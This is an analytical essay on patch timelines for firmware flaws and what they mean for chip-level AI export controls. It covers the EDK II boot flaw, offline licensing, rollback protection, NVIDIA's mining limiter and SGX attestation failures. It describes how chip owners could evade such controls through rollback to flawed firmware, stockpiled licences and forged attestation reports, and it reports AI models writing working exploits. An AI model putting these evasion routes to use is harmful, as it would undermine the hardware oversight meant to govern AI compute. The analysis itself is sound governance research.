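Anthropic, another AI developer, found the same flaw in early September using an unreleased research model given only the code. The model also wrote a fix, tests for it, versions for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked these before sending the fix to the maintainers.

The flaw then leaked, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). The fix entered EDK II's public code on 15 October, and TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October, rating the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10. Most owners still had nothing to install. On 28 October, *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) said only that patches for readers' systems might already be available or should be soon.

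The server maker HPE lists corrected firmware with build dates of 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). On 1 December, other firmware was still arriving model by model. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

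These dates are enough to calculate part of *E*. An attentive reader of the public code could have known of the flaw by 15 October at the latest. HPE's corrected builds are dated 27 to 29 days later, and a server whose maker had published no fix by 1 December had been exposed for at least 47 days. Neither figure includes the time the owner then takes to install the update and restart the server.

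The severity score describes the worst case, and most machines faced a smaller risk than 9.5 suggests. An attacker had to reach the machine in the short time it was starting over the network. Even then, the only sure result was a crash, because running code also required knowing which build of the firmware the machine had. Home computers rarely start this way, but MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) explains that data centres do it all the time to install, reinstall and recover servers, and that many servers try the network first whenever they power on. Owners who didn't need network starting could turn it off while they waited for the fix.

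By 2 December nobody had reported a real attack, although ThreatRoundup mentions reports of exploit code in three public repositories.

Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, lists at least two other broken embargoes from a single week that October. Someone posted details of a flaw called php2shell on a public forum a day early, and a batch of Linux kernel flaws went to a public mailing list instead of a private one. A governance scheme that assumes a flaw will stay secret until the chips are updated therefore depends on something that fails fairly often.

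EDK II runs on the host server, not inside the AI chip, so this flaw did not break a chip-level control. The repair still shows how long the middle stages can take, even when two well-equipped companies have found the flaw, one has supplied a working fix, and owners have good reason to want it.

### A shared component without a maintainer

The faulty driver is in NetworkPkg, a part of EDK II that has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026, TianoCore put NetworkPkg at the top of its list of unmaintained packages, according to The Hacker News, which cites Anthropic's account.

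An earlier warning came in January 2024, when the French security firm Quarkslab published nine flaws in the same package, collectively named PixieFail. These flaws also affected starting a machine over a network, and Quarkslab published them after a disclosure process that lasted months, according to SecurityWeek's *Remotely Exploitable ‘PixieFail’ Flaws Found in Tianocore EDK II PXE Implementation*. The attention did not lead to a permanent maintainer, and the 2008 mistake stayed in the code for almost three more years.

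Besides writing fixes, a maintainer who knows the code can judge whether a report is right, notice the same mistake elsewhere, and tell suppliers which older versions need attention. Without such a person, the finder has to do much of this work, as Anthropic did when it supplied tests and versions of the fix for older releases. Other developers in the project, who know the code less well, still have to review the result.

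The vacancy may explain part of the roughly five months between Google's discovery and the fix. The embargo probably explains part of it too, since publishing the fix early would have defeated the embargo's purpose. A smaller company that found such a flaw might not have been able to supply a finished fix.

AI chip suppliers could have the same problem. Chip companies buy parts of their designs and firmware from others, as Apple did with the USB controller behind one of its boot ROM flaws, and they also use open-source code. If an accelerator's licence check depends on a library that nobody maintains, the chip's manufacturer will have to repair the library.

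### How slowly other devices get their fixes

Surveys of other equipment give a rough idea of how the later stages go, and some of the worst figures are for home and office networking devices. The security company NetRise examined 24 routers, access points and range extenders from six makers, all of which shipped with firmware open to a wireless attack published in 2014. TechNadu's *Decade-Old Pixie Dust Exploit Risk Persists in Modern Wireless Firmware, Report Says* reports that the makers had patched only four, on average more than nine years after the attack became public, and that another 13 were still under support but had no patch.

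NetRise chose devices it knew were vulnerable, so its figures do not show how often makers get this right. Makers of cheap routers also earn little from maintaining old models. A company that sells AI servers for hundreds of thousands of dollars has more reason to issue updates, and its customers can demand them more easily.

Even expensive equipment can fall out of support. Binarly (2024) found an almost six-year-old flaw in lighttpd, a small web server program, inside the firmware of an Intel server product. Intel replied that the product had reached end of life and would get no more updates, so the flaw will stay in those machines for as long as anyone uses them. The same could happen with older AI chips if their owners keep using them after the manufacturer stops issuing firmware.

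Other surveys concern the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on a server's circuit board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the operating system isn't running. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reports that researchers at the company Lava found more than 36,000 controllers that were reachable from the internet and still open to a 13-year-old flaw. A scan by another company, runZero, found 86,000 controllers reachable from the internet, whether or not they had that flaw, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

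These scans pick out badly run machines, because a careful operator would not connect such a controller to the public internet. They also count the flaws still open at one moment rather than measure how long owners take to install an available fix. They do show that a flaw can stay open on tens of thousands of servers for more than a decade after its publication, without any owner deliberately resisting a repair.

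### Updating an AI data centre

AI data centres have professional staff and valuable equipment, so they should do better than this, but they also have particular reasons to delay updates.

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging results, so restarting one server usually stops the whole job. The operator then resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and loses any progress made since then.

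Stopping a large training run to update firmware adds little direct cost. Suppose a developer is training a model on 20,000 accelerators for 60 days and stops once to update them all. The update takes an hour, and the job loses the half-hour of work done since its last checkpoint. That comes to 30,000 accelerator-hours, or $75,000 at $2.50 per accelerator-hour. The whole run uses 28.8 million accelerator-hours and costs $72 million, so the stop adds about 0.1 per cent. Hardware faults interrupt large runs anyway, and developers already have the tools to resume them.

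A failed update worries operators more. The 20,000 accelerators in this example fill 2,500 servers, at eight per server. If one update in a thousand leaves a server unable to start, the operator loses two or three servers until technicians can repair them, which is tolerable. But a firmware fault that affects every server of that model could take down the whole cluster. New firmware can also make the chips slightly slower, or cause errors that appear only when thousands of them work together. Operators therefore tend to update a few machines and watch them for days or weeks before updating the rest in batches. Most of the cluster still has the flaw while they wait.

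Operators save firmware updates for planned maintenance. If an operator stops its machines every three months, a fix that arrives at a random time waits six and a half weeks on average and 13 weeks at most. The operator can arrange a special stop, but someone has to decide that the flaw is serious enough. Operators will find that easier to justify for a flaw that endangers their own data than for one that weakens a government's location check.

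An AI server also contains many separate pieces of firmware, often from different companies. The host has its start-up firmware, and the accelerators, the management controller, the network cards, the switches between the accelerators, the disks and the power supplies all have their own. Even one accelerator board can contain code from several makers, for example in the parts that regulate its power. Because these parts have to work together, the company that sells the server often tests a combination of firmware versions and releases them as a set. A fix for one part may then have to wait for the others, and an operator who installs it separately could end up with a combination that nobody has tested.

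The tools that deliver updates also need fixes. Administrators often install a server's start-up firmware through its management controller, so an intruder who controls that controller could install other firmware instead. In 2025 Binarly found two new flaws in the controllers on Supermicro's server boards. According to one of the researchers in *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, the team examined the code around an earlier flaw after Supermicro had patched it, and found worse problems. Each of these discoveries can mean that another fix has to go through the same stages.

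Large operators have some advantages. They know what machines they own, many of those machines are identical, and they can update a server while it is out of service for another repair. A cloud company with spare capacity can move customers' work off a server before restarting it. This is easier with many small jobs than with one training run that uses every server in the building.

### Whether AI-driven discovery helps defenders or attackers

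AI models have recently become much better at the first two stages. Microsoft used its Security Copilot tool to find several flaws in three open-source bootloaders, and estimated that the tool had saved its team about a week. On 28 May 2026, Arteris wrote that the leading security models from Anthropic and OpenAI had so far produced no findings in UEFI firmware, but Google's Gemini-based system found the EDK II flaw that same month.

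Finding flaws faster helps defenders most before a product ships. *Oxide joins Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Spring, 2026) reports that Oxide, a server maker, has been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model to find and patch flaws in its own code. Project Glasswing gives selected companies early access to Anthropic's security models, and Arteris lists NVIDIA among the members. If NVIDIA's engineers use such models to correct an accelerator's firmware before the first chip is sold, the fix does not have to pass through a chain of companies. The same is true of the boot ROM, which may be impossible to correct later.

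After a flaw is found in equipment already in use, people still have to fix it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used an earlier model to search widely used software and found thousands of serious flaws. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws it had found. A low figure was to be expected because the work was only weeks old, but part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had human experts check the reports first to avoid overwhelming the maintainers.

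Attackers can use similar models during the wait. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a set of Firefox flaws that the browser's developers had already fixed in the next version. The model produced working exploits 181 times, whereas its predecessor produced two in several hundred attempts. An attacker faces the same task after a fix becomes public, when many owners have not yet installed it. The model could also build exploits for closed-source programs, so chip manufacturers cannot rely on keeping source code secret to protect their firmware.

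Faster attackers matter more when installation is slow. Let *x* be the time an attacker needs to turn knowledge of a flaw into a working attack. The machine is in practical danger for *E* − *x*, or not at all if *x* is longer than *E*. Suppose *E* is 60 days. If *x* falls from 50 days to five, the dangerous period grows from ten days to 55. For a browser whose users nearly all have the update within a week, the same fall in *x* lengthens the dangerous period from nothing to two days. A model that writes the correction in an hour barely affects either result, because *E* consists mostly of the stages after the correction is written.

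Attackers seem to be exploiting disclosed flaws sooner. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, estimates that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed exploitation fell from 1.6 years in 2020 to 21 days in 2025. These figures cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited, so they are a poor guide to the chance of an attack on any particular flaw. HPE's corrected builds are dated 20 to 22 days after the EDK II advisory. At the 2025 pace, attacks would have begun at about the time the first updates appeared, but nobody had reported one 41 days after the advisory, perhaps because the attack needs access to the right network at the right moment.

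Two teams independently found the same 18-year-old flaw within about four months. That makes it more likely that others could have found it too, so keeping a flaw secret for half a year is riskier than before. But disclosing it sooner gives suppliers less time to prepare. AI could ease this conflict if companies also used it for the slower stages, such as adapting fixes to old versions of the code and testing them on many machine models. Anthropic's model did some of that work for EDK II. Owners would still have to decide when to stop their machines.

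Carlini and colleagues expect defenders, who will use models to remove flaws before releasing code, to benefit more in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term. For AI chips, the short term could last as long as the current generation of hardware stays in use. Chip-level controls also have a worse outlook than EDK II in one respect, because *i*, the wait before installation, has no upper limit when the owner prefers the flawed version.

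## When the chip's owner does not want the fix

An exported accelerator with a broken licence check can be worth more than a repaired one. Its owner can use it for work the regulator would refuse, or sell it at a premium to someone who cannot get a licence. The manufacturer cannot install the fix without the owner's cooperation, because the owner controls when the machine restarts and whether it connects to the internet.

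Offline licensing gives a regulator some leverage over such an owner. A chip that needs a new licence every week or so will stop working without one, and the regulator can withhold the licence until the owner installs the fix. This leverage disappears if the flaw is in the licence check itself.

### How an offline licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a more robust version six.

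A licence in this design is a small file that names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow how long the chip has been in use. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so an owner who replaced the key would invalidate the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.

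After secure boot, the chip does the following.

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence and compares the device identity in the file with its own. This stops an owner from copying one licence onto a thousand chips.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice.
3. It checks that the allowance makes sense (a negative number would not) and uses the regulator's public key to verify the signature.
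4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records its number.
5. It adds the granted cycles to a usage meter and starts normal work. The meter counts down with each clock cycle.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. It does no computing until it finds one.

Because step 4 comes before step 5, a power cut between them means the owner loses a licence rather than gaining a free one. Some versions slow an unlicensed chip instead of halting it completely. Ansari describes one from RAND, an American research organisation, that cuts the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 20,000 unlicensed chips would then do the work of 200 licensed ones.

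The record in step 4 is hard to protect. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, an owner can copy the memory before using a licence and write the old copy back afterwards. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the old copy also has a genuine signature. Petrie therefore suggests recording each licence in fuses, which nobody can reset, but guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare.

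### Rollback protection and the flawed release

An owner who wants to avoid the licence requirement can try to load older firmware that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. Only rollback protection, which uses a minimum version number stored in fuses, blocks that firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls rollback protection "a critical component" of firmware-based rules that change over time.

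The protection is only as good as the stored minimum. Suppose version 5 of a chip's firmware has no licence check and version 6 introduces one. Version 7 contains a mistake that lets the chip keep running when its meter is empty, and version 8 corrects it.

| Minimum version stored in the chip | Versions it will start | Can the owner avoid licences? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Yes, with version 5 or 7 |
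| 6 | 6, 7 and 8 | Yes, with version 7 |
| 8 | 8 | No |

An owner who has a copy of version 7 can install it on a chip with a stored minimum of 6, even if the chip has never run that version. Petrie writes that one vulnerable release "could be exploited indefinitely" on chips whose last update came before it.

The manufacturer cannot withdraw version 7 by taking it off its website, because the signature stays valid and the chip does not check whether the release is still approved. Version 7 will keep passing the chip's checks until the minimum version it accepts is raised to 8.

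On chips already sold, the minimum version normally rises when the owner installs version 8 and the new firmware, or a separate command, blows the necessary fuses. An owner who prefers version 7 won't install the update or run the command. Petrie recommends that the factory set the minimum on new chips before they ship. For older chips, Petrie wants the regulator to use attestation to confirm that the counter has advanced.

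Even cooperative owners have a reason to delay, because once a chip's counter reaches 8, they cannot go back to version 7 if version 8 causes problems. A cautious manufacturer might therefore publish a fix first and raise the minimum version some weeks later, after enough customers have tried it. Until then, updated chips would still accept the flawed version.

NVIDIA's H100 already has rollback protection, according to a product brief that Petrie quotes, but the brief does not give the amount of secure memory left for recording licences.

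### How scarce fuses delay a forced update

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 clock cycles. An accelerator running at 1.7 GHz gets through 1.7 billion cycles a second, so the licence lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

A chip in continuous use for five years (1,826 days) would need 268 of these licences. Fuses cannot store the count as an ordinary binary number, because going from 1 (written 01) to 2 (written 10) would mean restoring a blown fuse. The simplest method uses one fuse per licence. With 100 spare fuses, each licence would have to last at least 1,826 ÷ 100 ≈ 18.3 days for the fuses to cover the five years.

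Longer licences are convenient for the owner, but they delay repairs. Suppose a regulator learns of a flaw and refuses new licences to chips that still have it. A chip that has just started a licence can still run unrepaired for that licence's full length. If the owner also has *k* unused licences, and each licence lasts *L* days, the chip can run unrepaired for up to (*k* + 1) × *L* days.

| Fuses available for licences | Length of each licence | Longest wait with no reserve | Longest wait with three in reserve |
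|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9 days | 0.9 days | 3.7 days |
| 268 | 6.8 days | 6.8 days | 27 days |
| 100 | 18.3 days | 18.3 days | 73 days |
| 30 | 61 days | 61 days | 8 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 6 months | 2 years |

Petrie's figure of "10s or 100s" of spare bits covers most of the range in this table, so the same design could force an update within a week or only after half a year.

Restarts use up fuses faster. In Petrie's design, the chip loses whatever remains of its current licence when it loses power. An operator who restarts every three months will do so 20 times in five years and waste half a licence each time on average, or ten licences in all. The other 90 must then cover the five years, so each must last 20.3 days. If the version counter uses the same fuses, repairs also leave fewer for licences. Setting aside 20 fuses for increases in the minimum version would leave 80 for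 licences, so even without restarts each would have to last 22.8 days.

The licence also does not expire on a set date. An owner who runs the chip at half speed makes the licence last twice as long, although the total amount of computing stays the same. This suits a regulator who wants to cap a customer's total computing, but it is less useful to one who wants a security hole closed by a deadline.

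Petrie sketches an alternative that avoids the fuse problem. The chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs a reply to that number. An old reply will not match a new number, so the chip does not need to record which licences it has used. The later design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which puts the check into thousands of small circuits, uses this method with 128-bit random numbers. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25.

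The drawback is more frequent contact with the regulator. The off-switch design needs a new authorisation after every power-on, and each chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to get it. Operators who keep their data centres disconnected from outside networks may worry that stolen data could leave by the same route. The recommended licences last for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work. Some delay would therefore remain even if chips had plenty of fuses or did not need them.

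### Whether expiry can force an update

CNAS's 2024 report proposed using expiry to deal with reluctant owners. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would have a hardened security module that blocked the chip if its firmware, or any licence it required, was out of date. If someone found a vulnerability in the firmware or software, users would have "no choice but to update".

A module in a disconnected data centre cannot detect on its own that a newer firmware version exists. The licence could supply this information by stating the oldest firmware version it is valid for. Petrie's licence has no such field, and adding one later would not help, because firmware that was not written to check the field would still accept the licence. The regulator could instead issue licences only to owners who prove that they have updated.

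A commercial owner who would otherwise have ignored the update for years would have a good reason to install it before the last licence runs out. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, 20,000 idle accelerators cost $1.2 million a day, while stopping the same cluster for an hour to install an update cost about $75,000 in the earlier example.

Three months after the CNAS report, Chris Rohlf (2024) doubted that this would be enough. Rohlf compared such controls to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games. Rohlf argued that even if chips renewed their licences online, the controls would probably be harder to patch than ordinary software, because an adversary has the device. The implementation would therefore have to be "near perfect" to have long-term value.

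Which of them is right depends on where the flaw is. The table below assumes that a regulator has found a flaw and withholds licences from every chip that has not been updated.

| Faulty part | What the owner gains | What happens when licences stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to location checks | The chip can appear to be somewhere else | It halts once its licences run out, so the owner has to update |
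| Reports of completed work | The owner can hide a training run | The same |
| Usage meter, if it counts one cycle in ten | Each licence lasts ten times as long | The chip halts after as much as 68 days, not 6.8 |
| Record of used licences | One licence works again and again | Nothing |
| Signature check | The owner can write licences | Nothing |
| Halting mechanism | The chip runs with an empty meter | Nothing |

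CNAS's argument works for the first two rows, where the owner may value the flaw but cannot keep it without giving up the chip. In the last three rows, the owner no longer needs the regulator, so withholding licences has no effect. A partly faulty meter falls between these cases because the licence still expires, but takes longer to do so.

The design determines how many flaws belong in the last rows. If the code that answers location checks shares a processor and memory with the licence check, a memory error in the location code may let the owner take over the licence check too and stop expiry from working. A separate module reduces this danger because it has less code and is harder to reach from the rest of the chip. CNAS's promise was about vulnerabilities in the firmware and software that the module checks. Whether engineers can make the module itself nearly perfect is still disputed.

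CNAS pointed to the Secure Enclave in Apple's iPhones as evidence that a small security module can withstand attack. Rohlf agreed that the Enclave had largely held up, but thought it a weak guide because a state trying to get around export controls would invest far more than people who want to unlock a phone. Rohlf expected the state to extract the firmware, search it for flaws and try to steal the source code from the engineers who wrote it. This seems a fair objection to CNAS's comparison, though it does not show that a state would succeed against a small module.

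Rohlf more usefully suggests judging a control by the cost of defeating it on each additional chip, which is much lower for a flaw like the iPhones' than for one like the Xbox One's. If an attacker must use custom hardware to extract a different key from each chip, defeating the control on many chips would be expensive even if the module had a real flaw. Expiry would not force the chips' owners to update, but that expense might make the update unnecessary.

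The regulator also cannot force an update until it knows about the flaw. An owner who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret and continue applying for licences. Petrie proposes paying outside researchers to report flaws privately, if possible at the manufacturer's expense. Petrie also suggests relaxing export controls on a chip if nobody finds a significant bug in it, which would give the manufacturer a commercial reason to get the firmware right before release.

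### Stockpiled licences and older chips

An owner who expects the regulator to stop issuing licences can apply for extra ones and save them. If each licence lasts 18.3 days, an owner with five in reserve and one just started could keep a chip running for 110 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. If the owner bought the chips for a single training run, that might be long enough to finish it.

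Petrie proposes that regulators issue new licences only after seeing evidence that the owner has used the old ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a real-time clock, which keeps the actual date even when the chip is off, so that a licence could expire on a set date. But the owner has physical control of the clock and could try to slow it down, for instance by interfering with its power supply or temperature. The clock would also need a battery that the owner could not remove.

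Embedded off-switches make stockpiling licences harder without requiring the chip to track the date. Each licence works only with a random number that the chip has just generated, so an owner cannot collect licences for later use. The owner could request several in succession and build up a large allowance on a running chip, but the authoriser would see the requests. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

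None of these measures applies to chips that have never had a licence check (the ones with a stored minimum of 5 in the earlier example). Their existing firmware runs without a licence, and their stored minimum version still allows that firmware. A manufacturer can publish an update that adds licensing, but an owner who installs it gets only a new restriction.

Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to install the update where they can. Where they cannot, they could make it a condition of the favourable treatment that some customers receive when applying to import more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might work on a cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips. They would have little effect on someone who buys smuggled chips, who has no warranty to lose and does not apply for import approval.

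There are already many chips without a licence check. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. A licensing scheme would be of little use against a buyer who needs only a few thousand chips and can find them second-hand. Rohlf goes further, arguing that there is "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful GPU has the control, since an adversary will take the easiest path to the computing it needs. That overstates the case, because uncontrolled chips are limited in number and a buyer who needs 100,000 of the newest model cannot always replace them with older ones. Rohlf also points out that China was expected to start 18 semiconductor projects in 2024, and a foreign control would not be in any chips they produced.

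### NVIDIA's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict what customers do with GPUs they own. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid them for performing enormous numbers of calculations. Video-game players, for whom NVIDIA had designed the cards, could not find any to buy. On 18 February, Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver software for a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. NVIDIA would sell separate processors to professional miners.

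The limiter restricted only one use of the chip, so it had to tell one kind of work from another. Petrie notes that offline licensing is probably simpler to build because it does not have to do this. The limiter was also less secure than a firmware control, since much of it was in driver software that the owner installs. NVIDIA relied on signature checks to block modified versions of the drivers and the card's BIOS, its start-up firmware.

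The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Less than three weeks later, NVIDIA itself released a driver that lifted the limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the company had given version 470.05 to software developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. NVIDIA told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limiter in some configurations (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). According to Notebookcheck, mining speed rose from 25 million calculations a second to between 45 and 50 million.

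XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked* cites a finding by the Japanese site PC Watch that removing the restrictions required no change to the driver or the BIOS. The card accepted driver version 470.05 because NVIDIA had signed it, so nobody had to defeat the signature check. An AI chip's manufacturer could make the same mistake, since its engineers would also need firmware without the licence check for testing. If one such version left the company with a valid signature, it would bypass the licence check as well as any exploit.

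NVIDIA removed the driver from its site, but copies remained freely available. Smith explains that the company could not undo the release. The driver's signature was still valid and it had no expiry date, so cards already sold would still accept it. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could make around $5 a day in profit, so miners had a reason to keep using the old driver and refuse later ones.

The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, whereas industrial miners mostly used Linux, and because other checks still worked. These included a check for cards with the narrow data connections common in mining machines, which hold many cards each. A large operator therefore could not double its output just by installing the driver across a warehouse. This supports the case for several independent checks, since losing one did not remove the whole restriction.

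Ordinary rollback protection would not have prevented the problem. Smith points out that every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limiter, so the flawed version was the newest, like version 7 in the example above. NVIDIA needed a way to make cards reject that version in favour of a newer driver.

Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer. Driver 466.27 was more recent than the flawed driver, 470.05, despite its lower number, because NVIDIA develops several series of drivers at once. A rule that only rejected numbers below 466.27 would therefore have let the flawed driver through. Rollback counters for AI chips need their own numbering, in which a higher number always means a later security state.

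NVIDIA did not explain how the new cards enforced the requirement. Smith's educated guess was that the factory had blown one or two fuses so that the GPU would accept only a newer BIOS, which would require a newer driver. TechRadar's *Nvidia update reveals GeForce RTX 3060 anti-cryptomining refresh* points to the card's new device ID, the number a computer uses to identify the card's model, which an older driver would not work with. The two explanations are compatible, and both involve something the factory sets before the sale.

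The cards sold between late February and mid-May kept their old settings. NVIDIA told Smith that it would not label the revised cards differently, but Gigabyte listed its new ones as Revision 2.0 and the earlier ones as Revision 1.0, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Miners could therefore look for the older revision, which accepted the flawed driver. PCWorld relayed a report that NVIDIA planned to extend the limiter to other cards in the same series, again by shipping new versions. Owners of the first RTX 3060s could keep mining Ethereum profitably with driver 470.05 until September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

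## Proving to an outsider that a chip has been fixed

A regulator who withholds licences until an owner installs a fix needs a way to check that the owner has done so. The regulator can't rely on the owner's word if the owner benefited from the flaw, and an inspector can't tell which firmware a chip is running by looking at it. Verification matters even more in agreements between states. O'Gara and colleagues argue that rivals who suspect each other of cheating may all race ahead for fear of falling behind, and that claims each side can verify would ease this pressure. Petrie and Aarne want the hardware to supply the evidence, because states may not find a third party they all trust to inspect their AI programmes closely.

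Attestation is the main way to get such evidence from a chip. It can show which firmware version the chip is running, but only while the key that signs the reports stays secret. Researchers have extracted such keys several times.

### How a verifier checks a chip

In the earlier example, version 7 of an accelerator's firmware let the owner avoid licences, and version 8 fixed this. A regulator could find out in six steps which version a chip has.

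1. At the factory, the manufacturer blows a secret into the chip's fuses. The chip derives an attestation key from this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. Each time the chip starts, every stage of the start-up code computes a hash of the next stage before running it. These hashes are the chip's "measurements". The chip stores them, along with the firmware's security version number, where later code cannot alter them.
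3. The regulator's server, which acts as the verifier, sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip puts the random number, the measurements and the version number into a report and signs it with the attestation key. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old report.
5. The verifier checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the manufacturer. It also checks the manufacturer's revocation list, which names the keys that the manufacturer no longer vouches for.
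6. The verifier compares the measurements and the version number with its own list of acceptable ones. If the list begins at version 8, a chip running version 7 fails.

Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes much the same checks for the company's server processors and lets each verifier choose which ones to make. But a verifier that stopped after step 5 would accept any genuine chip, even a flawed one.

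An owner who keeps version 7 cannot get the chip to sign a report for version 8. The owner can still refuse to send a report, but a regulator who knows that the chip exists will notice.

### New firmware and new keys

Suppose version 7 also had a flaw that let the owner copy the attestation key from the chip. Version 8 could fix that flaw, but the owner would still have the copied key and could use it to sign false reports. The manufacturer therefore has to change the key along with the firmware.

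Designers can make the key change automatically. When the chip starts, it derives its key from the secret in the fuses and the firmware's security version number. The calculation runs in one direction, so firmware can derive the keys for its own version and earlier ones, but neither the firmware nor a thief who has its key can derive the key for a later version. The manufacturer then certifies the new key, and verifiers stop accepting the old one. In Intel's scheme, the certified key depends on both the processor and its security version, while a separate identifier stays the same through every update, so Intel can recognise a chip after its key changes.

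This recovery fails if the flaw exposed the secret in the fuses, because a thief could then calculate every later key. It also fails if the new firmware does not stop the leak.

Intel calls the process of fixing a chip and proving the fix to outsiders "trusted computing base recovery", after the set of parts that the chip's security depends on. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* numbers these recoveries, and the count reached 21 in February 2026, with five of them in the two years to that date. Owners can install some of these fixes while the machine keeps running, but others need new start-up firmware from the machine's maker and a complete restart.

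Many of the flaws behind these recoveries are ordinary ones that firmware can correct. A Google review of TDX, the Intel technology that isolates whole virtual machines from the server's operator, found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses. Intel patched all five vulnerabilities, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. In August 2026, Intel released firmware for another set of TDX flaws, which it rated high severity (Intel, 2026).

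### How recovery went for Intel's enclaves

The most detailed study of recovery in practice is of SGX, an older Intel technology. SGX runs a program in an "enclave", an area of memory that the machine's other software, including the operating system, should not be able to read. Its designers assumed that the operating system might be hostile, so SGX has had to stay secure against the people who run the machine, as a chip-level control would.

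In *SoK*, better known as SGX.Fail, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues first measured how quickly fixes became available. They downloaded every start-up firmware update they could find from six makers of computers and motherboards, and searched them for patches to six prominent SGX flaws. Of roughly 173,000 microcode updates, about 5,300 fixed one of these flaws on a particular model for the first time. The median delay between a flaw becoming public and a fix becoming available was 25 days for HP and 125 for Lenovo, and the median maker took 52 days. These figures are optimistic, because they leave out models that never received a patch and don't count the time owners took to install the updates.

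Microsoft delivered patches for three of the six flaws through Windows within a week. This protected the machines, but a verifier would still have rejected them as out of date. The processor derives its keys before Windows starts, so a patch that Windows loads comes too late to change the version in the attestation report. Intel has since added a way for operating systems to update the reported version on newer machines.

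Verifiers also made the opposite mistake of trusting machines that were still vulnerable. Researchers told Intel in December 2021 about ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed data from enclaves, and it became public on 9 August 2022. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still gave vulnerable machines its best rating, "trusted". Intel had planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after the flaw became public. After van Schaik and colleagues reported the problem, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines, but only to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

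Van Schaik and colleagues used this gap to break the Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep its users' transactions private. Every computer in the network held the same master key inside an SGX enclave, and a new computer received a copy after passing attestation. They bought a vulnerable server, registered it as any newcomer could, and extracted the key. The key would have let them decrypt every private transaction since the chain began, but they decrypted only their own.

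The network's developers stopped new registrations on 4 October 2022, three days after the researchers contacted them and 56 days after the flaw became public. They later replaced the master key, but this protected only future transactions. The study's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (SGX.Fail), explains that anyone who had registered a vulnerable computer before the freeze could still extract the old key afterwards. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the registered computers were potentially vulnerable. This estimate left out anyone who had deliberately avoided leaving a trace, and nobody can establish whether someone else took the key.

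The study's other case is closer to a chip-level control, because the adversary was the machine's owner. CyberLink's PowerDVD, which plays copy-protected 4K discs on a PC, used SGX to hide the discs' decryption keys from the person watching. CyberLink accepted machines whose attestation reports showed they were out of date, because few customers were likely to update their start-up firmware. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an unpatched processor and used it to sign a false report. CyberLink's server could not distinguish this report from a genuine one, and it sent the decryption keys to a program running without SGX protection.

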